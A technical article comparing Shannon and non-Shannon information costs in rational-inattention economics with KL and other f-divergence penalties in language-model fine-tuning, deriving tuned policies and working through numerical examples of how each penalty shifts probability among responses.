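# Non-Shannon information costs and f-divergence penalties in language-model fine-tuning

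## Shannon information costs and the KL penalty in fine-tuning

In economics, an information cost function specifies how much time and effort a person must spend to reach a given degree of knowledge before making a decision. In machine learning, engineers use a divergence penalty when they adjust a trained language model to score better on some measure of quality. They subtract from the score an amount that grows as the adjusted model moves away from the original. The standard versions of both come from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and they lead to nearly the same formula. Both fields now also use other measures, whose effects are easiest to see by comparison with the standard case.

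### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a probability distribution contains. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A certain outcome has entropy zero, and $M$ equally likely outcomes have entropy $\log M$. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, lists requirements that only Shannon entropy satisfies: uncertainty must be greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, an impossible outcome must add nothing, and the entropy of two variables together must equal the entropy of one plus whatever uncertainty remains about the other after learning it. Dropping the last requirement, additivity, allows other entropies.

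The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ coincide and positive otherwise. The average weights each outcome by its probability under $p$, so the order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Outcomes that never occur under $p$ contribute nothing, but a single outcome that is possible under $p$ and impossible under $q$ makes the sum infinite.

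Mutual information measures how much a signal reveals about something unknown. It is the entropy of the prior belief minus the expected entropy of the posterior belief, or equivalently, the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. A signal independent of the unknown has zero mutual information with it.

### Costly attention

In the economic model, a chooser picks one action from a list, and the payoff depends on an unknown state of the world. The chooser starts with a prior, a probability for each state, and can observe a signal whose distribution depends on the state. The chooser then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior.

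Christopher Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, gave an account of what the signal costs. He proposed that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite Shannon capacity. Economists call the resulting theory rational inattention. According to the review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), *Rational Inattention*, its distinctive feature is that the chooser can design any signal. The signal can be precise about some states and vague about others, and its cost depends only on how much uncertainty it removes. In older models, the chooser had access to one kind of information and decided only how much of it to acquire.

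Sims set a hard limit on mutual information. Later work more often assigns it a constant cost of $\lambda$ per nat. The two versions produce the same behavior in any single problem when $\lambda$ equals the limit's shadow cost, but they differ across problems. When the stakes rise, a chooser facing a constant cost per nat acquires more information, whereas one with a fixed capacity cannot exceed it. If the chooser learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same, the expected total cost of a well-designed series of questions is proportional to mutual information.

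The main result comes from Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. They begin by showing that signals can drop out of the problem. If two different signals led to the same action, the chooser would be paying to tell them apart without using the difference, so an optimal signal amounts to a recommendation of one action. The chooser in effect selects the probability $P(a\mid\omega)$ of each action $a$ in each state $\omega$, and pays $\lambda$ times the mutual information between action and state. Write $P(a)$ for the overall frequency of the action, averaged over states with the prior as weights, and $u(a,\omega)$ for the payoff. The optimal probabilities satisfy

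$$P(a\mid\omega) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\lambda}} .$$

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the marginal cost. Raising the probability of action $a$ in state $\omega$ yields the action's payoff in that state, at a marginal cost of $\lambda\log[P(a\mid\omega)/P(a)]$. At the optimum, payoff minus marginal cost must be equal across all the actions in use, or shifting probability between them would increase the expected payoff net of the information cost. Solving this condition for $P(a\mid\omega)$ inverts the logarithm and gives an exponential.

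Without the factors $P(a)$, this would be the multinomial logit, a formula widely used in applied research on consumer choice. The factors shift probability toward actions that looked good beforehand. They cancel when the prior treats all actions alike, since each action then has the same overall frequency. In general, the chooser chooses these frequencies to maximize the prior-weighted average of $\lambda\log\sum_a P(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}$.

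Take an employer who must hire or reject an applicant, an example that Maćkowiak and colleagues also use, here with simpler numbers. The applicant is suitable with probability 0.6. Hiring a suitable applicant or rejecting an unsuitable one pays 1, a mistake pays 0, and information costs $\lambda = 1$ per nat. A closed form in Dean's lecture gives the overall frequencies: the employer hires with probability 0.716 and rejects with probability 0.284. The logit rule then gives the behavior in each state. A suitable applicant gets the job with probability

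$$\frac{0.716\,e}{0.716\,e + 0.284} \approx 0.873,$$

while the employer turns away an unsuitable one with probability only 0.518. The prior has biased the inquiry itself, so that nearly half of the unsuitable applicants get through and few suitable ones are lost.

The inquiry is still worthwhile, with a net payoff of 0.640 against 0.600 from hiring everybody. It raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.6 to 0.731 and removes 0.091 nats of uncertainty. A rule with weights of one half each would also be right 73.1 percent of the time, but it would use 0.107 nats. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.5, the hiring frequency drops to 0.631 and both kinds of mistake become rarer. If $\lambda$ rises above about 2.47, the employer stops inquiring and hires every applicant. Rejection is then no longer in the consideration set, the economists' term for the actions chosen with positive probability.

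### Fine-tuning against a reference policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In fine-tuning, engineers call this assignment a policy. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations, and look for a policy $\pi$ whose responses people like better.

Nobody can write down a formula for what people like, so developers collect comparisons. A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these marks to an unseen reward $r(x,y)$:

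$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} .$$

Labelers choose two responses with equal rewards equally often, and they choose a response whose reward is one unit higher 73 percent of the time. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference. Developers fit a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number, by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted function is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward and is accurate, at best, on responses like those the labelers saw.

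The usual next step is reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses likelier. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state its standard objective, here for one prompt:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) .$$

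The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Practitioners call this penalty reverse KL because it is the divergence of the policy from the reference. Forward KL is the divergence of the reference from the policy.

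If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

The proof is to substitute $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective, which gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

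Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the same equation for the reward. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the logarithm links the policy to its implied reward. The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses and takes a great deal of computation to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The probability that people prefer one response to another is then a logistic function of two log-ratios that can be computed directly. Engineers can therefore train the policy on the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

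### The two formulas side by side

Dividing each solution by its default probabilities brings out the likeness:

$$\text{attention:}\quad \frac{P(a\mid\omega)}{P(a)} \propto e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning:}\quad \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The left-hand side of the fine-tuning formula is the density ratio, which is a response's probability under the tuned policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In both cases the ratio grows exponentially with payoff, at a rate set by the coefficient on the information cost or KL penalty. Suppose a reference policy gives two responses probabilities 0.716 and 0.284, the less likely response has a reward one unit higher, and $\beta = 1$. The tuned policy then produces that response with probability 0.518, the same figure as for the employer facing an unsuitable applicant.

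In fine-tuning, engineers fix the reference policy before tuning begins, and it doesn't change with the reward or the penalty weight $\beta$. In the attention model, the default $P(a)$ depends on the chooser's own behavior, as the employer's shift from 0.716 to 0.631 showed. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) characterizes mutual information in a way that makes the relation between the two problems exact. Mutual information is the smallest possible average, over states, of the KL divergence of the behavior in each state from a single distribution over actions, and the distribution that attains this minimum is the overall frequency $P(a)$. An attention problem is therefore a fine-tuning problem with states in place of prompts, except that the chooser also picks the reference, which must be the same in every state. The expression that the chooser's frequencies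 maximize is the average of $\beta\log Z$, the best value that fine-tuning can reach from a given reference.

Under the KL penalty, every response with some probability under the reference keeps some after tuning, however poor its reward, because an exponential is never zero. A Shannon-cost chooser can drop an action, but only by giving it a default weight of zero, which removes it in every state. The Shannon model also treats duplicate options differently from the plain logit. Suppose a traveler who is indifferent between a train and a red bus gains the option of an identical blue bus. Logit with equal weights assigns each vehicle one third, while Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveler treats the buses as one option and still takes the train half the time. A fixed reference policy does not correct for duplicates, so if it spreads its probability over many paraphrases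 of one answer, the tuned policy inherits the spread.

The two penalties also measure different things. An attention cost applies to learning about the state, which the chooser does not already know. A language model is given its prompt, and the KL penalty applies only to answering it differently from the reference model. If a model gives the same refusal to every prompt, its responses carry no information about the prompts, so an attention cost would be zero, but the KL penalty could be enormous. Conversely, a model that copies a reference whose responses vary greatly with the prompt has a KL penalty of zero, even though its responses reveal a great deal about the prompts.

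### Overoptimization

The exponent in the attention model contains the true payoff, whereas in fine-tuning it contains a proxy that can be wrong. If the reward model overrates a response by $\varepsilon$, that response's weight relative to correctly rated responses is multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Lowering $\beta$ to get better responses therefore also amplifies the effect of the reward model's errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 multiplies the relative weight by about 148.

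Overoptimization occurs when true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later work builds on their measurement. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then declined. As a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed $d(a - b\log d)$ under reinforcement learning and $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Larger proxies and more data improved the gold scores.

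In their experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward attainable at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. Its effect resembled stopping the training early, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization, which makes the divergence a poor measure for comparing methods.

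DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Extreme cases are easy to recognize in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimized models as ones that output nonsensical text.

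In more recent work, researchers take a KL budget as the accepted safeguard and study how large it should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they located the peak of the gold reward, leaving aside the decline beyond it. The height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theory, which treats response qualities as independent normal draws, the recommended KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, five hundred times as much data raises the allowed departure from the reference by only about six nats.

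A budget limits how far the policy moves, but the shape of the penalty determines where it moves. Under KL, the marginal penalty on a density ratio is its logarithm, which rises slowly, so raising the ratio from 10 to 100 adds only as much as raising it from 1 to 10. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this is too weak to keep a policy away from responses that the preference data barely cover. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO with a function that rises faster. Economists have changed the same part of the attention model by using posterior-separable costs. If another function replaces the logarithm, which responses gain probability, which ones vanish, and how much effect can an error in the reward still have?

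## How the shape of the penalty moves probability between responses

The logarithm in the marginal KL penalty is the derivative of a convex function of the density ratio. Other convex functions give other penalties of the same kind, and statisticians call this family f-divergences.

### Generators and link functions

For a single prompt, let $t(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the density ratio of response $y$. An f-divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of a convex function of this ratio:

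$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(t(y)\big), \qquad f(1) = 0 .$$

The function $f$ is called the generator. Because $f$ is convex and the ratios average to one under the reference policy, the divergence is never negative, and it equals zero when the two policies coincide. The derivative $f'$ is called the link function. Moving a small amount of probability onto a response whose ratio is $t$ adds $f'(t)$ times that amount to the divergence.

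Published lists of generators often differ, mostly in ways that have no effect. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged, because $t-1$ averages to zero under the reference. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) uses this to show that any differentiable generator has an equivalent with $f'(1)=0$, and the generators below all have that form. Rescaling a generator, however, rescales the divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the chi-squared generator as $(t-1)^2$, while Huang and colleagues write it as $(t-1)^2/2$, so a penalty weight of 1 in the first notation equals a weight of 2 in the second.

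The name "reverse KL" can also mislead, because sources use it for different generators. Engineers who fine-tune language models use it for $t\log t - t + 1$. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) calls that generator Kullback–Leibler and uses "reverse KL" for $t - 1 - \log t$, which the engineers call forward KL.

### Solving for the tuned policy

With an f-divergence penalty of weight $\beta$, the objective for one prompt is

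$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[\,t(y)\,r(y) - \beta f\big(t(y)\big)\big] .$$

The ratios cannot be negative, and they must satisfy $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,t(y) = 1$ so that the tuned probabilities add up to one. Only this second condition ties the responses together. Lagrange's method replaces it with a charge $\lambda$ per unit of probability, the same for every response:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[\,t(y)\,\big(r(y)-\lambda\big) - \beta f\big(t(y)\big)\big] + \lambda .$$

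Each response now poses its own problem with one unknown. Dividing by $\beta$ and writing $s = (r(y)-\lambda)/\beta$, the best ratio is the $t \ge 0$ that maximizes $st - f(t)$. The maximum, as a function of $s$, is the conjugate of the generator:

$$f^*(s) = \max_{t\ge 0}\,\{\,st - f(t)\,\} .$$

If $s$ rises slightly, this maximum rises by $t$ times the increase, because readjusting $t$ has no first-order effect at an optimum. The slope of the conjugate is therefore the best ratio itself, and the solution is

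$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = (f^*)'\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f^*)'\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right) = 1 .$$

When the best ratio is positive, it satisfies $f'(t) = s$, so the slope of the conjugate is the inverse of the link function. If $s$ is below every value of the link function, the best ratio is zero. The same formula applies to each state in Csiszár information, an attention cost that Bloedel and colleagues build from these generators. It is the average, over states, of the f-divergence of the behavior in each state from the single distribution over actions that fits best. With the reverse KL generator, it equals mutual information.

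When $f'(1)=0$, the constant $\lambda$ is the break-even reward, at which a response keeps its reference probability. Responses with higher rewards become more likely and those with lower rewards become less likely, so $\lambda$ lies between the lowest and highest reward. Adding a constant to every reward raises $\lambda$ by the same amount and does not change the policy. Rewards fitted to comparisons are therefore still sufficient, even though comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

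For reverse KL, the condition on $\lambda$ has an explicit solution, $\lambda = \beta\log Z$. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) obtains $\log Z - 1$ at $\beta = 1$ because its generator, $t\log t$, has slope 1 rather than 0 at $t = 1$. Most other generators require a numerical search. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, call the map from scores to probabilities the f-softargmax, allow any reference distribution, and compute the map by bisection. The sum of the tuned probabilities falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a computer can test the midpoint of an interval, discard the half that cannot contain the correct $\lambda$, and repeat.

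The KL solution has $Z$ as a divisor because subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. This property is special to the exponential, so the KL solution is a poor template for other penalties. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, write the solution for a general $f$ with such a divisor, but that form is correct only for reverse KL. In the three-response example below, with a top reward of 100 and a chi-squared penalty, dividing gives the best response a probability of 48 percent, while the correct figure is 99 percent.

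### The main generators

| Penalty | Generator $f(t)$ | Link $f'(t)$ | Density ratio at $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $t\log t - t + 1$ | $\log t$ | $e^{s}$ |
| Forward KL | $t - 1 - \log t$ | $1 - 1/t$ | $1/(1-s)$, for $s<1$ |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ | $t-1$ | $\max(1+s,\,0)$ |
| Mixed chi-squared | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2 + t\log t - t + 1$ | $t - 1 + \log t$ | $W(e^{1+s})$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $t\log t - (t+1)\log\frac{t+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2t}{1+t}$ | $e^{s}/(2-e^{s})$, for $s<\log 2$ |
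| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $-\tfrac12$ below one, $\tfrac12$ above | $0$ for $s<-\tfrac12$; $1$ for $-\tfrac12<s<\tfrac12$ |
| Cressie–Read, exponent $p>1$ | $\dfrac{t^p - pt + p - 1}{p(p-1)}$ | $\dfrac{t^{p-1}-1}{p-1}$ | $\max\big(1+(p-1)s,\,0\big)^{1/(p-1)}$ |

Here $W$ is the Lambert function, defined for positive arguments by $W(x)\,e^{W(x)} = x$. The Jensen–Shannon generator is taken from Wu and colleagues' table and is twice the usual one. The Cressie–Read family contains chi-squared at $p=2$ and approaches reverse KL as $p$ falls to 1. Its generator is also valid for $p$ below 1, and the family approaches forward KL as $p$ falls to 0.

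The formula in the chi-squared row takes the maximum with zero because probabilities cannot be negative. A parabola is also defined for negative $t$, and *A Spectral Framework* notes that the conjugate depends on whether these values are allowed. Formulas without the maximum can produce negative probabilities.

Total variation differs from the other divergences because its link function takes only two values when the ratio is not one. Moving probability from one response to another adds $\beta$ to the penalty per unit moved, however much has already moved. The best policy therefore takes all the probability from responses whose reward is more than $\beta$ below the highest, gives it to the top response, and leaves the other responses unchanged. If all the rewards are within $\beta$ of each other, the policy stays the same as the reference.

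### The upper tail

A rare response with an inflated reward can gain a lot of probability, and how much depends on how fast the density ratio grows at large $s$. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Since the break-even reward lies between them, no ratio can exceed the slope of the conjugate at $R/\beta$. This bound is $e^{R/\beta}$ for reverse KL and $1 + R/\beta$ for chi-squared. When the reward range is ten times the penalty weight, the bounds are about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues prove that the linear bound also holds, up to a constant factor, for the mixed penalty, which their χPO algorithm uses.

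With Cressie–Read exponent $p$, ratios grow roughly as $s^{1/(p-1)}$, so growth is quadratic at $p=1.5$ and like a square root at $p=3$. At $R/\beta = 10$, the bounds on the ratio are 36 and 4.6, respectively.

Under forward KL, the bound disappears once $R$ reaches $\beta$. The generator grows only linearly at large ratios, so the marginal penalty $1 - 1/t$ stays below 1 however much more likely a response becomes. Jensen–Shannon and total variation have the same weakness, with ceilings of $\log 2$ and one half. *Beyond Squared Error* (2024) makes the consequence explicit by adding a term to the definition of an f-divergence for outcomes that the reference never produces. That term is their total probability multiplied by the generator's limiting slope. The slope is infinite under reverse KL and chi-squared, which rules out such outcomes, but it is 1 under forward KL, so a large enough reward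 makes them worthwhile. Bloedel and colleagues exclude generators with a finite limiting slope from their main analysis by assuming that $f(t)/t$ grows without limit.

If a policy gives probability 0.99 to a response that the reference produces once in a billion attempts, and scales down all other responses in proportion, the reverse KL divergence is 20.5 and the chi-squared divergence is about 490 million. Forward KL is only 4.6, nearly all of it due to the probability taken from the other responses, and it would still be 4.6 if the favored response were a thousand times rarer under the reference.

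### Which responses disappear

The link function's limit as $t$ approaches zero determines whether fine-tuning can reduce a response's probability to zero. If the limit is minus infinity, the penalty rises at an unbounded rate as the last of a response's probability is removed, so every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability. Economists call this an Inada condition. In Bloedel and colleagues' attention model, it makes the marginal cost of conclusive evidence infinite. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the mixed penalty all satisfy it.

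For chi-squared the link stops at $-1$, and a response gets exactly zero if its reward is at least $\beta$ below the break-even level. Before any response reaches zero, the solution is simple. The break-even reward is the average reward $\bar r$ under the reference policy, and

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta}\right) .$$

Every response keeps some probability as long as the lowest reward is less than $\beta$ below the reference average. All Cressie–Read penalties with $p>1$ have a similar cutoff, at $\beta/(p-1)$ below break-even. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) deliberately uses exponents above 1 to train classifiers that give many classes a probability of exactly zero. Roulet and colleagues tried training losses from the same family on language models, and an exponent of 1.5, between reverse KL and chi-squared,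 performed well across several tasks. Their experiments changed the loss used for prediction, so they do not test the exponent as a penalty on reward maximization.

Exact zero probabilities cause a problem in preference optimization. DPO recovers a response's reward from its density ratio, but under a chi-squared penalty, a ratio of zero gives only an upper limit on the reward. Huang and colleagues add a KL term to the chi-squared penalty for this reason. Ordinary language models also cannot assign a probability of exactly zero, only approach it, because they compute probabilities with exponentials.

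There are two natural ways to combine chi-squared with KL, and they have opposite effects on the upper tail. Huang and colleagues add the generators. The marginal penalties then add up, and at large ratios the chi-squared part dominates, so growth stays linear. Bloedel and colleagues instead average the conjugates, with a small weight $\epsilon$ on the KL part, which gives a density ratio of

$$(1-\epsilon)\max(1+s,\,0) + \epsilon\, e^{s} .$$

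This also keeps every response's probability above zero, but it brings back exponential growth. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the exponential term overtakes the linear one when $s$ is about 6.6. That growth may be harmless for a chooser whose payoffs are correct and bounded, but this would be a bad choice for an engineer who distrusts large reward values.

### Three responses

Suppose a reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and $\beta = 1$. Under a reverse KL penalty, the unnormalized weights are $0.90$, $0.09e \approx 0.245$ and $0.01e^5 \approx 1.484$. They sum to 2.629, so the third response's probability rises from 0.01 to $1.484/2.629 \approx 0.565$.

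Under chi-squared, the average reward is $0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14$. The density ratios are $0.86$, $1.86$ and $5.86$, and the rare response gets 5.9 percent of the probability. Forward KL and the mixed penalty require solving for $\lambda$ numerically, which gives 4.01 and 0.17 respectively. The last two columns of the table show what happens to the rare response when its reward rises to 10 and then to 100.

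| Penalty | Common response | Middle response | Rare response, reward 5 | Rare response, reward 10 | Rare response, reward 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 9.3% | 56.5% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| Forward KL | 18.0% | 2.2% | 79.8% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Chi-squared | 77.4% | 16.7% | 5.9% | 10.8% | 99.1% |
| Mixed chi-squared | 82.5% | 13.1% | 4.4% | 8.6% | 92.8% |

The middle response has a reward of 1 in every row, but the change in its probability depends on the break-even reward. Under chi-squared, break-even is 0.14 and the response's probability almost doubles. Under reverse KL, break-even is 0.97 and the probability hardly changes. Under forward KL, break-even is 4.01 and the probability falls by three quarters.

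The low figures for chi-squared can help or hurt, depending on whether the reward is accurate. If the rare response's true value is 5, the chi-squared policy earns 0.46 on average and the reverse KL policy earns 2.92. If the 5 is a mistake, the chi-squared policy does less damage because it produces that response less often.

No single value of $\beta$ under reverse KL reproduces the chi-squared curve across rewards. With $\beta=2.69$, reverse KL gives the rare response a probability of 5.9 percent at a reward of 5, matching chi-squared with $\beta=1$. At rewards of 10 and 20, however, reverse KL with the same weight gives 28.5 and 94 percent, while chi-squared gives 10.8 and 20.7 percent.

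The penalties also differ greatly in how a response's rarity affects its final probability. Consider the case where the reward is again 5, but the rare response's reference probability is one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, and the common response gets the difference. The rare response's final probability is then about one in eight million under reverse KL and about six in a billion under chi-squared, but still just under 80 percent under forward KL.

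At a reward of 100, the chi-squared calculation needs an extra step. The average reward is 1.09, so the formula would give the most common response, which the reference produced nine times out of ten, a ratio of $-0.09$. Its probability is therefore zero, and one must solve for $\lambda$ again with the other two responses. This gives $\lambda = 1.9$, with ratios of 0.1 and 99.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 99.1 percent. The most common response has zero probability at any reward of 91 or more, and at 101 the middle response also reaches zero, leaving all the probability on the third. Under reverse KL, the other responses would keep positive probabilities, but these would be too small to matter.

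So the chi-squared penalty slows concentration but doesn't prevent it. It puts all the probability on one response when that response's reward exceeds every other's by at least $\beta$ divided by its reference probability. A single long answer may have such a small reference probability that it can't achieve this lead. However, the reference probabilities of responses with the same reward add together. If a reward model overrates all flattering answers equally and the reference policy flatters a tenth of the time, a lead of only $10\beta$ is enough to put all the probability on flattering answers.

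### The Arrow–Pratt coefficient

In the economics of risk, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient measures how sharply a utility function curves, as the ratio of its second derivative to its first. Bloedel and colleagues apply the same ratio to the conjugate:

$$A(s) = \frac{(f^*)''(s)}{(f^*)'(s)} = \frac{1}{t\,f''(t)} .$$

The first derivative of the conjugate is the density ratio, so $A$ is the rate at which the ratio's logarithm rises with $s$. With $\lambda$ held fixed, a small increase $\delta$ in a response's reward multiplies its probability by about $1 + A\,\delta/\beta$.

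For reverse KL the coefficient is 1 everywhere. For chi-squared it is $1/t$, so once a response has become ten times more likely, further reward raises its probability a tenth as much in proportional terms. For forward KL it is $t$ and for Jensen–Shannon it is $1+t$, so a response becomes more sensitive to reward as its probability rises. The coefficient is $1/(1+t)$ for the mixed penalty and $t^{1-p}$ for the Cressie–Read family.

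All Cressie–Read penalties, including both directions of KL and chi-squared, have a coefficient of 1 at $t=1$, so they are nearly interchangeable when reward differences are small compared with $\beta$. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 5, setting $\beta = 50$ gives the rare response a probability of 1.10 percent under reverse KL and chi-squared and 1.11 percent under forward KL. The shape of the penalty matters only once tuning moves some ratios well away from 1.

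The coefficient also measures how sensitive a response's probability is to reward errors. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with $\lambda$ held fixed, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its probability by 148 under reverse KL. Under chi-squared, the same error makes a response that would have kept its reference probability 6 times likelier, and moves one at 10 times its reference probability to 15 times. Below a ratio of one, $1/t$ is greater than 1, so chi-squared is more sensitive than reverse KL. Underrating a response that would have kept its reference probability by just 0.1 eliminates it under chi-squared, while under reverse KL it keeps 37 percent of that probability. The mixed penalty has a coefficient below 1 at every ratio, so it dampens the effect of both overrating and underrating.

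The change in the logarithm of two responses' relative odds is the integral of the coefficient over the interval between their values of $s$. Under reverse KL, this equals the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$ and depends on nothing else about the menu. In the example, the odds of the middle response against the common one rise from 0.1 to 0.272 whatever the rare response's reward. Under chi-squared, they rise to 0.216 when that reward is 5 and 0.223 when it is 10, and when it is 91 the common response has probability zero. Under chi-squared, a mistake in one response's reward therefore changes the relative odds of two others that the reward model rates correctly.

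Wu and colleagues found the same ratio while studying an algorithm that repeatedly chooses responses, collects preferences and refits the reward. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall from the best regularized policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Their bound is proportional to the largest value of the coefficient, which is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL, and below 1 for both a mixed chi-squared penalty and the sum of the two KL divergences. In simulations with ten actions and a linear reward, the mixed chi-squared and summed KL penalties also produced smaller shortfalls than reverse KL.

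The comparison is somewhat biased toward the alternatives. Each is reverse KL plus another convex penalty, so at the same weight it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Each shortfall is also measured on that penalty's own objective, so a smaller shortfall does not necessarily mean better responses.

The reciprocal of the coefficient, $t f''(t)$, also affects exploration. Li and colleagues studied bonuses that developers add when fitting a reward model to encourage the policy to try responses it has rarely produced. They prove that a standard bonus of this type has no effect on the policy under reverse KL, where $t f''(t)$ is constant. Under chi-squared, where it rises with $t$, the same bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference, the opposite of its purpose.

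### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Machine-learning texts usually describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that when a simple distribution is fitted to a target with several peaks, a mode-seeking fit captures one peak and a mode-covering fit spreads over all of them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for the labels, which is that forward KL penalizes a model for missing places where the target has probability, while reverse KL penalizes it only in places where the model puts probability.

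These labels describe how a model fits a fixed target that it cannot match. A penalty in fine-tuning instead helps define the target. For a given reward, reference policy and weight, each divergence has its own optimal policy, and a sufficiently flexible model can match that policy exactly, leaving no misfit for the labels to describe. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) accepts that the contrast is usually clearest when the model cannot represent the target. But it also reports that, even with a model that could match the target, minimizing reverse KL moved probability onto a subset of the target's categories within a few gradient steps. The labels may therefore help predict the early course of training even when they don't describe its end point.

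These labels are least reliable for the upper tail. In the example, forward KL gave the rare response 80 percent and reverse KL gave it 57, although "mode-covering" suggests that a forward KL penalty will keep probability spread out. Forward KL does keep a small amount of probability on every response the reference favors, because the density ratio of a poor response shrinks in proportion to one over its distance from the top reward, far more slowly than an exponential. The ranking therefore reverses when the rare response's reward rises to 10, where the common response keeps 9.0 percent under forward KL and 0.4 percent under reverse KL. Chi-squared fits neither label, since it can remove a common response entirely but is the slowest of the three to promote a rare one at moderate rewards.

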